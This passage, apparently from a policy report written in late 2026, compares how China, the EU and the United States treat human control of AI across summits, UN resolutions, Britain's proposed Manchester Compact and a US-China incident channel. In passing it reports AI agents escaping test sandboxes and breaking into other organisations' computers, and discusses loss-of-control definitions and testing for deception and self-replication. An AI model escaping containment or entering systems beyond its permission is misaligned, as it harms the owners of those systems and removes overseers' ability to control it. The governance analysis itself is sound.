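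China, the European Commission and more than 50 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The delegations of all EU member states had voted to endorse it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

Britain and the United States refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

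The statement didn't define control, so neither objection was about the definition. A strong paragraph on AI systems that evade their operators might have appealed to Britain, but it would hardly have persuaded Vance. The American refusal is better evidence of opposition to regulation and rivalry with China than of a disagreement over what control means.

A year later, the United States, China and the EU all signed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Russia (ThePrint, 2026). Counts of the signatories vary slightly. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports 88 countries, while Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, which may include later additions.

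The declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", which include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and training people to use AI. A revised draft, circulated in Brussels as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), opens with the idea that AI's promise depends on humanity sharing its benefits. One pillar covers secure and trusted AI, but none specifically covers human control. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the text, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

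The lack of commitments probably explains why the United States could sign. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, so the US signature is weak evidence of agreement.

### The UN resolutions, panel and Global Dialogue

At the United Nations, the three powers began by supporting each other's proposals. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July, with American support, it adopted a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Both resolutions are non-binding and leave out military AI.

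The American draft does address control, in a form familiar to European lawyers. It encourages human oversight of AI systems that make or support decisions about people, for example by having someone review automated decisions. Such a review would help a job applicant rejected by a ranking program, but it has little to do with an AI agent that has left its test environment. The Chinese draft is about who has access to AI at all, which is closer to supply-chain control.

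In August 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies, again without a vote. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence, meant to inform policymakers without telling them what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other participants, with the first two sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution lists human oversight among the Dialogue's subjects but does not name loss of control, although "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is broad enough to let a delegate raise it.

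The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 experts. China and the EU's members were among the 117 states in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This is the clearest refusal, because the United States objected to the panel itself before its scientists had written anything, about control or any other subject.

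### Where each power would rather negotiate

China prefers the UN, or a new organisation with a wide membership. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China asks governments to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", the same phrase Xi used in Shanghai in July 2026. China also calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. The initiative therefore combines technical control with room for state control of AI services and opposition to American chip restrictions. A government that wanted to endorse only technical control would have to negotiate a separate text.

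Premier Li Qiang followed this with a 13-point action plan in July 2025. It supports the UN panel and Dialogue, and calls for shared testing, exchange of information about threats, and emergency responses. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, saying that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In November 2025, Xi took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea, where he called for AI to be a "public good for the international community", according to TechInformed. Shanghai was the organization's likely headquarters.

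These reasons appeal to countries that can't afford their own frontier models, and exclusion from advanced chips is a real grievance. But an organisation based in Shanghai would also give China more influence over the rules, which American officials could dislike even if they understood the word *kekong* correctly.

The EU supports UN cooperation too, but it has put more legal effort into the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, is separate from the EU. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments that ratify it must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and ensure oversight suited to the context and the risks. It exempts national security, and each government can choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private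 companies. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

The EU has a practical reason to support this treaty because the European Commission regards it as compatible with the AI Act, and the EU can implement most of it through that law. The Biden administration signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but the United States is not bound to apply it without ratification. China neither helped draft the treaty nor signed it, and a treaty on democracy would be awkward for the Chinese government however the text defined oversight.

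The United States now prefers bilateral deals and technical work with selected partners. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members test models together and compare methods. The EU, Britain, Japan and Singapore belong to it, but China does not. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. Washington has also been building an AI defence partnership with Britain, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). In September 2026 it agreed with China on a safety channel, CBS News reported (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

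Technical networks have an advantage over declarations because two institutes that run the same test on the same agent have to agree on what counts as evading control, or their results won't match. But a network without China can't show whether Chinese testers would count the same behaviour as evasion.

The table shows how each power responded to the main texts.

| Text | China | EU | United States | Does it name AI escaping human control? |
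|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Indirectly, as "issues of control" |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Member states agreed | Drafted | No, but it encourages human oversight |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Yes, in detail |
| UN resolution on AI capacity, July 2024 | Drafted | Member states agreed | Supported | No |
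| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | No, but it requires oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | No |
| UN panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | Agreed | Member states agreed | Let it pass, then voted against the panel's members | No, but human oversight is a topic |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not among its seven pillars |

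### The International AI Safety Report's definition

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, which has come closer to a shared definition of loss of control than any of the declarations. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 experts contribute to it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

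When a text calls for human control, a Chinese official might have the Party in mind, while an American officer might think of the chain of command. They don't have to settle who should be in control to use the report's definition, because it refers to "anyone". The developer, the Party and the officer would all have lost control.

The definition is also much narrower than the one in the EU's Code of Practice. The agent that spent two days in a wholesaler's computers arguably met the Code's definition for as long as nobody at the developer knew where it was. It would not meet the report's definition, because the developer found it and could shut it down. A treaty that used the report's definition would therefore cover a catastrophe but not most of the incidents that might warn of one.

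The 2025 report separates active loss of control, in which an AI works against the people supervising it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it properly because they trust it too much or can't follow what it does. The passive kind relates to the European experiments with recruiters and radiologists. The report also records that experts disagree about how likely either kind is.

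About 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China, the EU and Britain backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States did not. Backing the report doesn't commit a government to its conclusions, but China has continued to back the text that describes the danger most fully, while the United States withdrew its backing without proposing another definition.

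### Trump and Xi at the APEC summit

In September 2026 Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) pointed out that this contrasted even with Xi's position. The UN vote of 117 to 2 supports the description of the White House as isolated, at least institutionally.

Trump repeated the position before foreign leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on November 19. He called the technology "almost completely good", rejected robust regulation, and said the United States would not allow anything "to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He did not name a rule he wanted to stop.

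That sentence uses "control" to mean something bad that governments do to companies, whereas the memorandum Trump's own White House issued in June treats controllability as something good that operators need. The two uses are compatible, but a foreign diplomat who proposes a text on "control of AI" could easily get a reply about the meaning they didn't intend.

On the same day, Xi told Trump in a separate meeting that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two men as a contrast, which is fair but incomplete, because Xi also had other priorities at the summit. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called AI an engine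 of growth and urged APEC's members to apply it widely, improve data governance and let data cross borders securely. The day before, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), he had asked business leaders for partnerships in AI.

Neither man's remarks committed APEC to anything, because its members work by consensus and make only voluntary commitments. The EU is not a member.

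### Britain's Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham's immediate worry is recursive self-improvement, which version 3.0 of the Chinese framework also describes as a danger that has begun to appear. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, the EU and the United States, in 2027. It wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

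1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All three powers could probably accept the first guardrail now. It resembles the American definition of controllability, the purpose of the EU's Article 14, and Xi's phrase about human control. It also does not specify who "people" are.

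The second would require more, because current reporting rules mostly don't cover harmless escapes and don't oblige anyone to tell a foreign government. The third is less of a problem for Washington than it may look, since the companies that signed the White House accord in September have already promised to use outside auditors. Outside assessment is optional for Chinese developers, so Beijing would have to ask more of them. In the fourth, the term "bad actors" could revive old differences, because a British official would think of terrorists and hackers, while the CAC might include people who criticise the Party.

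No official response to the compact from Beijing, Brussels or Washington was known by early December, but earlier statements give some idea of what to expect. Xi and the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, had both said much the same as Burnham's main sentence. Washington had opposed new institutions. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies. Washington made the request during its own G20 presidency, while commerce ministers and technology executives were meeting in North Carolina (The News International, *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry*, 2026).

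The compact, as Britain has described it, does not create an oversight body. Trump could therefore sign a list of principles, as his administration did in Delhi, and still oppose an inspectorate. But a text mild enough for Washington to accept might add nothing to the Bletchley Declaration.

One alternative is to go ahead with whichever countries agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. A smaller group could agree on stricter rules. But Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. This seems right for loss of control in particular, because most of the strongest models are American, the best open-weight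 ones are Chinese, and a compact without either country would mainly bind governments whose companies don't build such models.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The three governments may then have more specific terms to accept or refuse, such as how soon a developer must report an agent that has evaded its controls.

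## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Each government described the arrangements in three sentences. Neither description includes any limits on what the two countries may build. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained what counts as an incident or who would send the warning.

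### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The two governments had last held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Those talks stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another meeting, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved frontier systems.

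When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. The Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue after the summit but gave no date, and the US government at first announced nothing similar, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS found the discussion of AI and chips surprisingly muted, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined the trip at the last minute. Trump did tell reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had brought up American ones.

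Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by July the two governments were planning AI talks for September. The talks took place in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called them the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official Chinese description of the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a standard diplomatic phrase.

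Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time, a contrast Roytburg (2026) drew in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

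SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, considers the role of trade officials in handling AI safety an improvement in its essay *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026). Foreign ministry and State Department officials dominated Biden's summits with Xi in 2023 and 2024. Only a handful of trade officials attended, and industry had no reported role. In 2026, Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng took part in both the May and September summits, and technology chief executives attended the banquets. SIPRI credits this mix of people with letting the leaders discuss more concrete arrangements.

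However, combining AI and tariffs in one negotiation makes it harder to limit the AI talks to shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, misuse for weapons and unreliable systems, as MacCarthy and Schonander advised. They wanted the two governments to keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the AI talks. If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could easily collapse too. MacCarthy and Schonander also recommended that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, but the summits' guest lists give more information about the officials than about the experts.

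Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. He flew straight to Washington, although the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York and China has emphasized its support for the UN. SIPRI interprets his choice as a sign of how much he valued direct talks, especially on trade and AI safety.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday, September 25, and China published its list of "deliverables and understandings" on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the AI passage from each. The two passages match closely except in what they call the technology.

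| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control | Not in the passage on the dialogue and channel | Not in the list, but in Beijing's separate readout |

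The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't mention this agreement or use the term. Chinese officials continued to say "AI" in October and November. If Xi did agree to the term, he seems to have accepted Trump's use of it without committing to use it himself.

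This lets both leaders claim a small success. Trump can tell his supporters that even Xi accepts his word for the technology, while Chinese officials don't have to explain at home why they are repeating an American slogan.

The difference shouldn't matter in practice, because Trump's renaming order, signed four days after the fact sheet, kept the legal definition of AI. An American lawyer would therefore read "SI incident" as any AI incident. But a newcomer who took the term in its older sense might conclude that the channel covered only machines that don't exist yet, and so excluded all the agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026.

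The statement in Beijing's readout of the summit that "AI must be kept under human control" is more important. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times report, contrasts Xi's remarks with Trump's repeated dismissals of fears about AI. Neither the American passage on the dialogue nor the Chinese list, where AI is seventh of eight items, includes a similar statement about human control.

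The omission of human control from the list suggests that it was Xi's own position rather than something the two governments had agreed on. If Trump had accepted the sentence, Chinese officials would have had good reason to list it.

Washington does not seem to oppose human control itself. The White House's June memorandum requires "controllable" AI, and in November Bessent endorsed something close to Xi's sentence. But in September Trump was trying to avoid any suggestion of new regulation. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that he wanted to leave policy "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. If he had signed a statement with China about human control, anyone who wanted a federal AI law could have cited it against him.

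The sentence requires almost nothing of Xi. It doesn't specify which humans are in control, so the CAC can read it as support for the rules it already enforces. It also lets China present itself to other countries as the more cautious of the two powers. Foreign Minister Wang Yi used it this way on October 23, when he told two American visitors that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

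### What could go through the incident channel

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. He adds that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each government would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

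American descriptions of the channel's scope have varied, which could lead to different decisions about the same event. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security. The September 25 text covers "SI incidents" of any kind, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" ones.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and it escapes and gets into the computers that schedule ships at a large Chinese port, leaving 30 ships waiting outside the harbour for an afternoon. This is plainly an AI incident, but people could disagree about whether it is serious or affects national security. The answer might depend on whether one of the ships belonged to the Chinese navy.

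Without a warning, the port's engineers would find an American AI system inside Chinese infrastructure, and officials in Beijing would probably assume it was an attack. A message in those first hours explaining that it was an accident and how to shut the system out could be extremely valuable, which is the best argument for having the channel.

Before the message arrives, the US government has to learn of the escape, which the company may have no legal duty to report. An American official then has to decide that the case is important enough to pass on and find the right person in China. If the only contacts are the people who met at the trade talks, the warning could reach a commerce official on a Saturday night, while the port needs a list of compromised accounts.

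Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government whose attack had been discovered would also claim it was an accident. The company's activity logs could help show what happened, but they might also reveal how an unreleased model works, so American officials might hesitate to send them. The September texts don't provide for inspections or any other way to check a warning. The two governments could still exchange evidence, but officials would have to work out how to do so during a crisis.

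Because the two governments understand control differently, they could also disagree about what counts as an incident. If an American agency broke into a Chinese network using one of the hacking models that worry China's state security minister, Beijing would consider it a serious AI incident. Washington would see no loss of control, because the model did what the agency directed, and would be unlikely to report its own espionage over a hotline. The CAC might also regard large numbers of AI-generated political videos as a safety incident, while an American official would probably see its complaint as a request for censorship.

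Open-weight models also complicate incident warnings. Bessent wants each country to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents "involving its models", in EconoTimes' paraphrase. But when Kimi K3 escaped from its sandbox, an American firm was running the Chinese model, so Beijing might have had nothing to report. It would make more sense for the operator's country to send the warning, whoever made the model.

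Separately, the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An AI-guided drone that strayed towards a Chinese ship could therefore fall under the memorandum, the AI channel or both. Having two working channels is better than having one, provided that the people who staff each know about the other.

Neither text restricts the development or release of models. Such restrictions were never a realistic prospect in September, because Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development. He thought a slowdown would help China catch up, and he can accept an incident channel without giving up that view.

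### Bessent's speech on testing and human judgment

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10, when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the aim was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before their release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

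The second phrase is the closest that a senior American official had come to Xi's "under human control". The two are similar enough that diplomats could probably combine them in one sentence. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also uses the word "judgment", but Bessent applied it to AI in general. He didn't specify whose judgment he meant, just as Xi didn't specify whose control.

The promise about testing is more useful because it describes something people could do. It is also surprising, since federal testing is voluntary for American developers and China's compulsory tests deal mostly with forbidden content. If each delegation only described its official procedure, the Americans might learn little beyond how to compile the 2,000 politically sensitive questions used in China's tests.

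A better agenda would cover how to build a test environment that an agent can't leave, which engineers on both sides need to know because both countries' models have escaped from sandboxes. They could compare the faults that let agents out and the alarms that failed to go off. Sharing this would give a rival little military or commercial advantage. The agenda could also reasonably include tests for deception and self-replication, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs.

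Tests of hacking or biological skills would be much harder to share because they can reveal dangerous information. For example, a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains a fair amount of information about how to do it. MacCarthy and Schonander want cyber and weapons risks on the agenda. That is sensible if the two delegations discuss general methods, but neither is likely to hand over its test questions.

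Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries and said that their interests would not always coincide, but he described rivalry and risk management as compatible. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

### Shenzhen, and the session promised for November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting that year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into a specific definition.

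The term "guardrails" suggests limits as well as dialogue, but no official list of guardrails is known, and Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention any. It quotes Xi as asking for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and reports no remark by Trump on the subject. The nearest thing to a published guardrail is Bessent's later description of an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions, which AsiaOne reported and no Chinese text confirms. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. That speech is compatible with a private understanding with Xi, but it would have made a published set of joint rules awkward.

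It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Both September texts included a promise to hold one, but it had not yet taken place on November 17. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit doesn't mention it. No agenda, list of participants or result was known by early December.

The governments might count the summit as the promised exchange. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and the two leaders exchanged views on AI, which is all that the September texts require. But this would barely fulfill the promise, because SIPRI had expected a technical dialogue, and the presidents cannot compare ways of testing AI without defining it. Officials may also have met quietly and published nothing.

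The two leaders are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September both said they intended to attend each other's summits. No AI agenda for Miami is public. In Shenzhen they agreed to keep the trade truce that expires in January, so they may spend less time on tariffs in Miami. They also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the overall relationship, which would be an obvious place for AI commitments.

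Even a modest result in Miami could make the channel usable. The two governments could name an office at each end that answers at any hour, and give three or four examples of incidents they would report. Neither step would slow down American or Chinese developers or require a common theory of human control.

### What analysts make of it

CBS News reported that the summit in Washington "produced no major breakthroughs", but analysts thought the steps towards cooperation were important because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. SIPRI also describes achievements to build on. Berkowitz concludes from the agreement that a president who talks mainly about beating China has acknowledged it as a serious competitor in AI.

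Others saw much less in the visit. The Manila Times report describes it as "marked more by pomp than substance". Mills quotes Greer, who helped to negotiate it, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". That is a little hard to reconcile with the White House's announcement of a new channel the same week. The channel still had to be worked out, and Greer may have regarded it as only an idea.

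In July, before any details of the agreement were known, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended a modest exchange of technical practices that the two countries would not have to negotiate, rather than anything like an arms control treaty. By that standard, the agreement's lack of substance is not a fault, and a dialogue without binding commitments is sensible. A treaty would need inspectors and definitions, and the two governments would probably have spent years arguing about both.

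A modest exchange is useful only if both sides keep meeting. The Geneva talks of 2024 also looked like a beginning, but more than two years of silence followed. Only one session since then is certain, held during trade talks in September. The sceptics are right that the texts contain very little. The optimists could still be right about the habit of communication, but one confirmed meeting doesn't establish a habit, and the uncertainty about November weakens their case.

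A publicly reported first use of the channel, even for a minor incident, would be much stronger evidence. If Washington told Beijing about an escaped agent that had read a few files and done no harm, Chinese officials would learn what an American warning looks like and be more likely to believe the next one, which might concern a port or a power grid.

### No seat for the European Union

The dialogue and the channel are bilateral. Neither the American passage nor the Chinese list includes the EU as a participant or mentions passing warnings to a third country. The channel would have no role if an American AI agent broke into a port in Rotterdam instead of one in China. If the agent broke into both, China might hear about it from the United States before the EU did.

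If OpenAI or DeepSeek sells models in Europe, the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents from the company and fine it, whereas the dialogue only lets the US and China exchange views. But the EU's powers work through companies, so they don't give European officials a contact in Beijing to call when a Chinese model is found on a German hospital's computers.

Wang's wish to discuss "globally applicable" rules with the Americans could also worry Europeans. If China and the United States agreed on common methods for testing models, most of the world's leading developers might be using them before other countries had any say. The AI Act would still apply in Europe, but the Commission would have had no part in designing the tests. Such an agreement is a distant prospect, as the two governments haven't yet published a telephone number for their incident channel. For now, the EU has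 to rely on readouts, like everyone else, to learn what China and the United States have told each other.

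## Whether the different meanings of control prevent agreement

China, the EU and the United States are closest on technical control and furthest apart on chips and on what chatbots may say. The table shows their policies under each of the four meanings of control.

| Meaning | China | EU | United States | Overlap or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical control | Official guidance calls for circuit breakers, but tests for escape are voluntary | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk of losing control | Security agencies require it in what they buy, and some states make developers publish safety plans | Overlap in aim, differences in who must act |
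| Human oversight | Guidelines advise it for AI agents | Legal duty for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Commanders stay responsible, but companies have no general federal duty | Partial overlap |
| State control of AI services | Political tests and filing before launch | Bans on some uses and content, with no political test | Political conditions on federal purchases only | Conflict |
| Supply-chain control | Independence from foreign chips and software | Dependence on foreign models and computing power | Limits on China's access to chips, and no vendor "off switch" for military systems | Direct conflict between China and the US |

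The conflict over chips is hard to avoid, because keeping advanced chips from Chinese laboratories gives China more reason to want independence from the United States. The conflict over speech is easier to set aside, since China can keep testing chatbots for forbidden political topics while the United States doesn't, as long as no agreement between them has to cover content. Europe's main problem is its dependence on foreign technology. The Harvard philosopher Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, describes the EU as committed to rights but short of technological power, since American and Chinese companies build most frontier models.

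Analysts disagree about whether these differences rule out an agreement. Some think both governments fear a runaway AI enough to cooperate on that alone. Critics reply that the two would sign the same text for incompatible purposes. Others think the wording hardly matters, because rivals who can't check on each other won't accept limits, however well defined.

### Is a shared fear enough?

The case for limited agreements rests on self-interest. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September talks, argues that the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other, as long as both understand how bad losing control of a frontier model would be. In its view, the Communist Party's fear of losing power is motive enough for China. The Washington think tank suspects that Beijing worries less about Chinese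 laboratories, which it believes it can manage, than about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

Chinese officials have talked as if they had this fear. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American research institute, collects their statements. In July 2026 Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Three years earlier, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang's remark is hard to read as a request for censorship. But the memo's purpose is to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it doesn't show how often Chinese officials say less encouraging things, and officials can easily make such speeches without acting on them.

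What happened in September is better evidence. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the talks:

1. A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns.
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI.
3. A working group, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment and control.
5. A joint statement by the two presidents.

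By the end of the month, the governments had agreed on something like the first and third. They had not produced the definition, which fits the idea that warnings and meetings are possible without one. But they also hadn't agreed to publish research or issued a joint statement. Neither required a definition, so something besides vocabulary was holding them back.

The missing definition matters because both sides had an interest in having one. Around the start of September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called in a post for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. The think tank saw this as a possible starting point. It also acknowledged, citing the researcher Zilan Qian, that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many ways and that either side can always find a reason not to agree. For example, Washington might see a Chinese open-weight model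 that is excellent at hacking as a security threat, while Beijing might see it as successful competition.

CCTV set the further condition that any rules must bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress thinks this condition was mostly met already, because the Trump administration had held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its review. That is a fair reading of the facts, but the administration had kept the review framework secret, and Chinese officials could hardly accept as proof rules they couldn't read.

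The report suggests that the American delegation could avoid definitions altogether by starting with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and letting the Chinese ask questions.

### What the Chinese and American documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts. Researchers fluent in both languages read 44 documents line by line in the original, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They extracted 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or governance method it discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled their differences by discussion.

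| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing companies and experts together |
| Moderate | Weak robustness, bias, models that nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on inputs, liability, trial projects |

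This looks promising for cooperation in general, but less so for cooperation on loss of control. The strong overlaps are on subjects such as reliability, which matter to anyone who sells software. Evasion of human control falls under "dangerous capabilities", together with self-replication, hacking and weapons. In that category, the researchers found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models acting autonomously or escaping oversight, while the American documents discuss the subject much more widely.

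Countries can also assess different things under the same topic. Chinese and American documents both mention dangerous chemicals. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, tested for them under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, so it tested whether a model produces forbidden text. In the American documents, the concern was how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what that person could find on the internet. A model could pass one test and fail the other, so a Chinese and an American official who both reported that it was "safe on chemicals" would be talking about different results.

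The study is already dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, five months before China released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes a passage about AI seizing control from humans. A new comparison would probably find more Chinese concern about control. It might find less American concern, since 161 of the 189 American passages came from federal executive documents, and Trump has revoked the most important of these, Biden's order. The researchers also left out the EU, state laws and international declarations, and didn't measure how consistently different people would label the same passage. They acknowledge that common ground between documents doesn't show where talks would be most useful.

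### Would an agreement be empty, or help the censors?

Risse objects to the purpose of Chinese AI governance. China's data and privacy laws look rather like Europe's, but they give way to "national security" and "social stability", which in practice mean what the Party needs. A government that can enforce its rules but has no commitment to rights produces, in Risse's words, "enforced repression". Whether better enforcement is good therefore depends on what the rules are for.

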